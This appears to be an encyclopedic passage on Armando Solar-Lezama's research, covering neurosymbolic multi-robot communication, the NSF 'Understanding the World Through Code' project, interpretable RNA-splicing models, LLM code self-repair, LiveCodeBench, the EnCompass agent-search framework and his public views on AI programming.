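DreamCoder uses a neural network to find programs, but the programs it finds contain no network. Neurosymbolic programming also includes systems that run a network and a program side by side. Solar-Lezama told MIT CSAIL Alliances that neural networks are very good at recognising that a problem resembles a familiar one, but less good at following exactly how one line of code affects another. Formal reasoning is strong at the second task, so he wanted to combine it with neural networks.

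Inala, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Neurosymbolic Transformers for Multi-Agent Communication*, did this for teams of simulated robots that must reach their goals without colliding. The MIT authors included Solar-Lezama and Martin Rinard, and the University of Pennsylvania authors included Osbert Bastani. Each robot can see roughly where the others are but not where they are going, so it needs to get that information from them. A neural network called a transformer can learn to coordinate the team, but every robot then has to receive messages from every other. Ordinary neural-network training cannot easily reduce this communication because it works by small adjustments, whereas a robot either contacts another or does not.

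The team first trained the transformer with full communication. They then searched for a short program that decides whom each robot should contact. They scored candidates by how closely the robots' movements matched those produced by the original transformer and by how much communication the busiest robot had to handle. Finally, they retrained the transformer using only the messages the program allows.

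In one task, two groups of robots cross paths from opposite sides. The program's first rule has each robot request information from the nearest robot within a certain range of directions, which helps it avoid its neighbours. The second adds a robot chosen at random from those at least 3.41 units away, which belong to the other group. If this choice followed a fixed rule instead, many robots might pick the same one and overload it.

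In the two formation tasks, the combined system did about as well as the transformer with full communication, and the busiest robot had less to handle than under any other method tested. In a third task, where the robots had to divide the goals among themselves, it did slightly worse than full communication. All the tests were simulations. A person can read the rules for who talks to whom, but not how the neural network chooses the movements. Bastani, Yewen Pu and Solar-Lezama had gone further in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), training a decision tree, a series of simple tests, to replace the network altogether.

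### Understanding the World Through Code

In 2020 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) funded a much larger attempt to apply these methods to science, called "Understanding the World Through Code". Solar-Lezama led the project, with partners at the University of Pennsylvania, Caltech, Rice, Stanford and the University of Texas at Austin. The funding came from Expeditions in Computing, the programme that makes the largest single awards in NSF's computing directorate. The grant was $10 million over five years and had 12 principal investigators, according to UT Austin's *New Partnership Aims to Demystify Artificial Intelligence "Black Boxes"*. Two of them, Swarat Chaudhuri and Isil Dillig, were at Austin. The MIT team included Regina Barzilay, Michael Carbin, Tommi Jaakkola, Rinard and Phillip Sharp, according to MIT CSAIL's *Armando Solar-Lezama wins NSF Expeditions Grant*.

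Machine learning can often predict the result of an experiment without showing scientists why it happens. The project aimed to learn models more like those scientists write by hand in code, so that researchers could examine them and plan new experiments. It focused on organic chemistry, RNA splicing, cognitive science and computer systems. The grant also paid for a summer school on neurosymbolic programming at Caltech. Omar Costilla-Reyes, a research scientist in Solar-Lezama's group, described the school in MIT CSAIL's *CSAIL researchers team up for neurosymbolic programming summer school* as a way to build momentum for the research.

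NSF's award record lists a budget period from 1 April 2020 to 31 March 2025, so the funding has ended unless NSF extended it. The papers credited to the grant in NSF's repository vary in how closely they follow the original plan. LaSR, which looks for short formulas that fit a set of data, is close to it. It uses a language model to describe ideas that recur in its best formulas, then uses them to guide the next round, much as DreamCoder reuses functions. Boltz-1 is an open-source model that predicts the three-dimensional structures of biological molecules about as accurately as AlphaFold 3. It may be more useful to biologists than LaSR, but it is a deep-learning model, not the readable code that the project promised.

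The group has also made progress on a scientific problem, RNA splicing, in which a cell cuts some stretches out of the RNA copy of a gene and joins the rest before using it. SpliceAI, an earlier neural network, predicts the cutting points very accurately but gives little indication of how. Gupta, Yang and colleagues divided the problem in two in *Improved modeling of RNA-binding protein motifs in an interpretable neural model* (2024). One part of their model marks where each of 79 human proteins is likely to attach to the RNA, starting from laboratory measurements. Another uses those marks, along with likely cutting points, to predict where the cuts will be.

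To keep the second part from reconstructing the whole RNA sequence from the marks and becoming another black box, the researchers let each protein mark only about 0.18% of positions on average, too few for a full reconstruction. They also allowed training to adjust the laboratory-based marks slightly, which raised accuracy from 65.3% to 78.6% in a like-for-like comparison. To check that the adjusted marks still represented proteins, they fed them to a second part trained only on the original marks. Accuracy rose from about 68% to 71%, which would be hard to explain if the adjusted marks had become a private code between the two parts.

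The model is less accurate than SpliceAI, and the researchers treat its second part mostly as a black box. But a biologist can delete one protein's marks and see which predicted cuts change. Deleting marks this way showed that the model's correct prediction for one exon (a stretch that the cell keeps) in the gene *DNAH14* depended mainly on the marks of two proteins, RBM41 and TRA2A, which a laboratory could then test.

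## The present group and his public views on AI that writes code

### Members and recent projects

Most of Solar-Lezama's recent papers concern large language models (LLMs), the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT and today's coding tools. The group's MIT CSAIL web page does not yet reflect this work. It lists Sketch and three other projects. Castor designs a database's storage around the queries it will have to answer. SyMetric speeds up the search for programs, such as one that builds a given solid shape, by measuring how far apart two programs are. VSRL trains software by trial and error while provably keeping it within safety limits. The page credits these three projects to Jack Feser and Nathan Hunt, both of whom it also lists as alumni. It names 23 alumni, ten of them at universities, including Ellis, Bastani and Nadia Polikarpova.

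The papers are a better guide to who is in the group now. Zhening Li, the lead author of the paper on a tool called EnCompass, is one of Solar-Lezama's doctoral students, according to Caltech's *Helping AI Systems Recover from Mistakes and Find Optimal Solutions*. Alex Gu, another MIT graduate student, led a long survey of AI for software engineering in 2025. Theo Olausson, who worked on Stitch, apparently still works with Solar-Lezama, since *A Tale of Two Temperatures* (2026) acknowledges one NSF grant for supporting both "A. S-L." and "TX. O." That paper is about diffusion language models, which fill in a text over several rounds instead of writing it from left to right.

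Solar-Lezama also works with the Singapore-MIT Alliance for Research and Technology. *MeMo* (Quek, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote with Daniela Rus and others, explores using a model as a memory. Another paper from the alliance, *Adaptive Problem Generation via Symbolic Representations* (Yeo, Jeon and colleagues, 2026), shows more clearly how his older methods carry over to LLMs. It describes a training method meant to make small, freely available models better at mathematics, for users who cannot afford the largest models or cannot send them private data. The method rewards a model for each correct answer, so it needs problems that have reliably correct answers and are hard enough to teach the model something. An LLM can invent problems, but it may get the answers wrong.

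Yeo and colleagues therefore turn each word problem into equations before changing it. Suppose Ann has three times as many stamps as Ben and they have 24 between them, so that a = 3b and a + b = 24. An LLM might change these to a = 4b + 1 and a + b = 26. An ordinary algebra program then solves for a = 21 and b = 5, and the LLM writes a new story around the new equations. The small model attempts the problem, and if it succeeds too easily, the system revises its instructions for altering equations. These instructions came to require fractions and solutions with several steps. Further checks keep the system from making problems hard just by making them long or badly formatted. Starting from 100 problems, the method raised average scores by 8%, compared with 4% for training on the original problems alone.

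### Repairing a program or starting again

When an LLM writes a faulty program, a user can ask for a new attempt or show the model its mistake and ask for a correction. *Demystifying GPT Self-Repair for Code Generation* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023), which Solar-Lezama co-authored, compared repair with new attempts that took the same effort, using programming problems and models that included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The gains from repair were often modest and sometimes absent. The models' explanations of what was wrong with their own code seemed to limit repair, because it worked much better when a stronger model or a person supplied the explanation. A revised version of the paper appeared in 2024 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

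Tests like these are misleading if the problems were in a model's training data. LiveCodeBench, a benchmark that Solar-Lezama, Gu, Naman Jain, Koushik Sen and others presented at ICLR in 2025, avoids this by continually collecting new problems from programming contests and recording when each appeared. Testers can then use only problems that are newer than a model's training data. Some models did markedly worse on the newer problems, which suggests that their training data included some of the older ones. Newer models have long since surpassed those in both studies, so the scores are now of historical interest, but recording the problems' dates is still a sound precaution.

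### EnCompass

EnCompass helps programmers build AI agents that make many attempts and keep the best. It is for agents in which an ordinary program sets the steps and calls an LLM for some of them. A bad response at an early step can spoil everything that follows, so programmers add code for trying again. According to MIT News' *Helping AI agents search to get the best results*, adding this code can take as much effort as writing the original agent. The code also gets mixed in with the agent's own steps, which makes it awkward to try a different approach later.

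Li, Solar-Lezama and colleagues (2025), in *EnCompass*, separated the two. The programmer writes the agent in Python as if the LLM always responded well. Before each step that may go wrong, the programmer adds the instruction `branchpoint()`, and after it `record_score()`, with a number for how well the step went. EnCompass then works as follows:

1. It runs the agent as far as the first branchpoint and saves its state, which consists of the place it has reached and the values of its variables.
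2. A search strategy picks one of the saved states. EnCompass copies that state and runs the copy to the next branchpoint, which gives the LLM a new chance to respond.
3. EnCompass saves the new state with its score and returns to step 2.
4. When the search ends, EnCompass returns the result of the best complete run it has found.

A branchpoint is a little like a hole in a sketch, because the programmer marks where a choice has to be made and leaves the choice to a search. Computer scientists call this style angelic nondeterminism, as if an angel made every open choice correctly. Sketch can analyze all the values a hole might take and prove that the finished program is right, whereas EnCompass can only call the LLM again and compare scores, so it depends heavily on the quality of those scores.

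The programmer can change the search strategy by changing a few settings, and the choice can greatly affect the chance of success. Suppose an agent has to translate three functions, gets each one right half the time, and has a reliable test for each. Running the whole agent four times takes 12 translations and has a 41% chance of producing at least one run with all three right. Making four attempts at each function before moving to the next also takes 12 translations, but succeeds 82% of the time. Real tests are less reliable, and a translation that looks fine can cause trouble later. Beam search allows for this by keeping several of the best partial results at every step.

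Li and colleagues added search to three existing kinds of agent, with EnCompass and without it.

| Agent | Lines in its core | Lines added without EnCompass | Lines added with EnCompass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translator from Java to Python | 597 | 423 | 75 |
| Hypothesis Search, for grid puzzles | 11 | 21 | 8 |
| Reflexion, for programming problems | 20 | 27 | 9 |

For the translator, the version without EnCompass also needed 20 new functions and indentation changes to 189 existing lines. The programmer had to split the agent into separate steps and pass all its variables from one step to the next by hand, which made it hard to see what the agent was doing. These figures measure lines of code, though, not the hours an independent programmer would save.

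The translator was also the main test of whether search improves results. It works through a project file by file, translates each Java method into Python with an LLM, and has the LLM write test inputs and the code to run both versions on them. Its score is the percentage of these tests on which the Java and Python outputs match. Li and colleagues first compared six strategies on 622 lines of Java from an MIT programming course. Beam search applied both to whole files and to the methods inside them scored highest. It clearly beat four of the others, but its lead over the runner-up was small enough to be due to chance. Each doubling of spending improved the score by roughly the same amount.

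They then tried the winning strategy on four larger projects from the same course, 5,756 lines in all, at a cost of about $14 to $39 a run. It did better overall than two simpler strategies that cost the same. MIT News reports an improvement of 15 to 40 percent over the agent without search across the five projects, using 16 times as many LLM calls. Caltech describes it as a rise from 15 percent to 40 percent, which would be a much larger gain. An LLM wrote the tests, so a high score could partly reflect easy tests.

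With Reflexion, which revises its programs when they fail tests, extra independent attempts helped more than extra rounds of revision, consistent with the self-repair study. On the grid puzzles, the two strategies the team compared did equally well.

EnCompass is less useful when the LLM decides what to do next, because there is no fixed series of steps to search over. The programmer also still has to decide where to put the branchpoints and how to score each step. Solar-Lezama worked on the project with Asari AI, which funded it, and the paper lists both Asari AI and CSAIL as his affiliations.

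### What software engineers do besides writing functions

Many well-known tests of AI programmers ask for a single short function. Solar-Lezama told MIT that popular accounts reduce software engineering to "the undergrad programming part", in which a programmer is given a specification and implements it (*Can AI really code?*, 2025). His survey with Sen, Ellis and others, *Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering* (Gu, Jain and colleagues, 2025), describes the other work involved.

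The survey covers code generation, but also transforming, testing, analysing and maintaining existing code. Transformation includes tidying up a program's structure, making it faster and translating it into another language. Maintenance includes writing documentation, reviewing colleagues' changes and answering questions about how a program works. The survey lists formal verification separately from testing.

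Gu and colleagues rate each task on three measures:

- **Scope** runs from a single function, through a file or class, to a whole project.
- **Logical complexity** is low for a routine program that stores and retrieves records, and high for one in which many threads safely share data.
- **Human intervention** ranges from a person who gives the AI small pieces to fill in, to an AI that does nearly everything and consults a person only when it has to.

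Renaming something throughout a large project takes little thought but changes many files. Moving a bank's software from the old language COBOL to Java is both a large task and a difficult one. More than 220 billion lines of COBOL are still in use, fewer and fewer people can read them, and a mistake could be dangerous. Gu and colleagues expected AI to do well on migrations that were large but logically simple, and to struggle with changes that crossed components. They wrote that such changes often needed substantial human oversight.

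The paper names nine bottlenecks. Several come from the code itself. A large project may not fit into the text a model can consider at once, rare languages and specialised libraries provide little training material, and libraries change after training ends. Models also have trouble planning long pieces of work, understanding how a whole project fits together, and dealing with difficult logic or unfamiliar subjects. Searching a project for relevant code is difficult, for example. Solar-Lezama told MIT that standard search methods are "very easily fooled" when two pieces of code do the same thing but look different. Stitch has a related weakness because it compares programs as written.

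The remaining bottlenecks are the use of programming tools, collaboration with people, and evaluation. Gu complained to MIT that he often gets back a large, unstructured file with superficial tests and no indication of the model's confidence in each part. On evaluation, MIT's article singles out SWE-Bench, in which a model must fix a reported problem in a public project. This is more realistic than writing one function, but a typical task still involves only a few hundred lines, and the answer may have been in the model's training data.

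The proposed remedies fall into three groups: better data, better training and better ways to use trained models. Data could record how programmers work, such as which code they keep or throw away and how they restructure it over time. In training, models could practise in realistic programming environments, adapt to a company's own code and learn to work with people. Trained models could search for code by what it does, work with programmers' existing tools and be made easier for people to supervise. Solar-Lezama expected progress to come from "research results taking bites out of each one of these challenges separately". This research agenda offers no evidence that the remedies will work.

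### What he has said in public

His forecasts were more cautious in a podcast he recorded for MIT CSAIL Alliances, apparently in 2023. He said machines could already do "programming in the small" very well, such as writing a short script or a program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers. He contrasted this with a request for something like Microsoft Word. Modern applications run from hundreds of thousands to tens of millions of lines, and he saw "nothing I think really in the pipeline" to suggest that AI was close to working at that scale.

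He also had a reason for doubt that did not depend on size. Much of the work on a large application is finding out what it should do, which means talking to the people who will use it, learning how they really work, and asking which compromises they would accept. He thought machines might manage this "someday" but were nowhere near it at the time. Rewriting an existing program avoids the difficulty because the old program serves as the specification, and engineers can consult it whenever the new version behaves differently. People who want a new application have no such reference and often do not yet know exactly what they want. In an undated profile based on the same conversation, *The Reality & Potential of Program Synthesis with Professor Armando Solar-Lezama*, Woods reports that Solar-Lezama wanted to "push back" on the idea that people no longer need to learn programming.

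Despite this caution, Solar-Lezama wrote that AI's ability to write code was likely to transform software development, in the abstract for his 3 April 2023 talk, *AI will program itself* (Solar-Lezama, 2023). He was more interested in what else this ability could do. He argued that if a machine can express what it knows as code, people can build AI that is more reliable and better able to examine its own knowledge. This idea underlies his work on science and neurosymbolic programming.

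By December 2024 he had told the New York Times that AI lacked some of a programmer's basic skills. According to MIT News, he said that reasoning about a piece of code and tracking down a bug across a large system were "things that the current models really don't know how to do". In April 2025 he gave two talks on AI and software engineering to MIT's industrial partners. The abstract of the first, from MIT's Industrial Liaison Program, describes AI as "revolutionizing software development" and lists control, reliability and trust in the code AI writes as topics.

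When he discussed the survey with MIT in July 2025, Solar-Lezama said the new tools were "way more powerful than any we've seen before", but that there was a long way to go before they delivered the automation people expected. In the same article, Gu said the goal was to amplify programmers, not replace them. Solar-Lezama had made a similar point in the podcast, saying he wanted programming systems that help people while keeping them in control. Discussing EnCompass in February 2026, he told MIT News that as LLMs become part of everyday software, programmers need efficient ways to use their strengths and work around their limitations.

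Solar-Lezama gives his broadest view of AI in a later podcast, MIT CSAIL Alliances' *How Enterprises are Getting AI Wrong with MIT CSAIL Professor Armando Solar-Lezama*. It is undated but must be from 2025 or after because it covers "vibe coding", which means telling an AI what a program should do and leaving most of the code to it. He says vibe coding is transforming daily work for people who already know how to program, and that those with the strongest foundations benefit most. He also thinks software development is becoming a capital-intensive business for the first time, and warns about simple attacks on AI agents. He divides the public debate about AI into utopians, alarmists and skeptics, and says all three are wrong. This is the closest of these statements to a position on wider AI risk, but it is too general to show what he thinks about any particular danger or about regulation.
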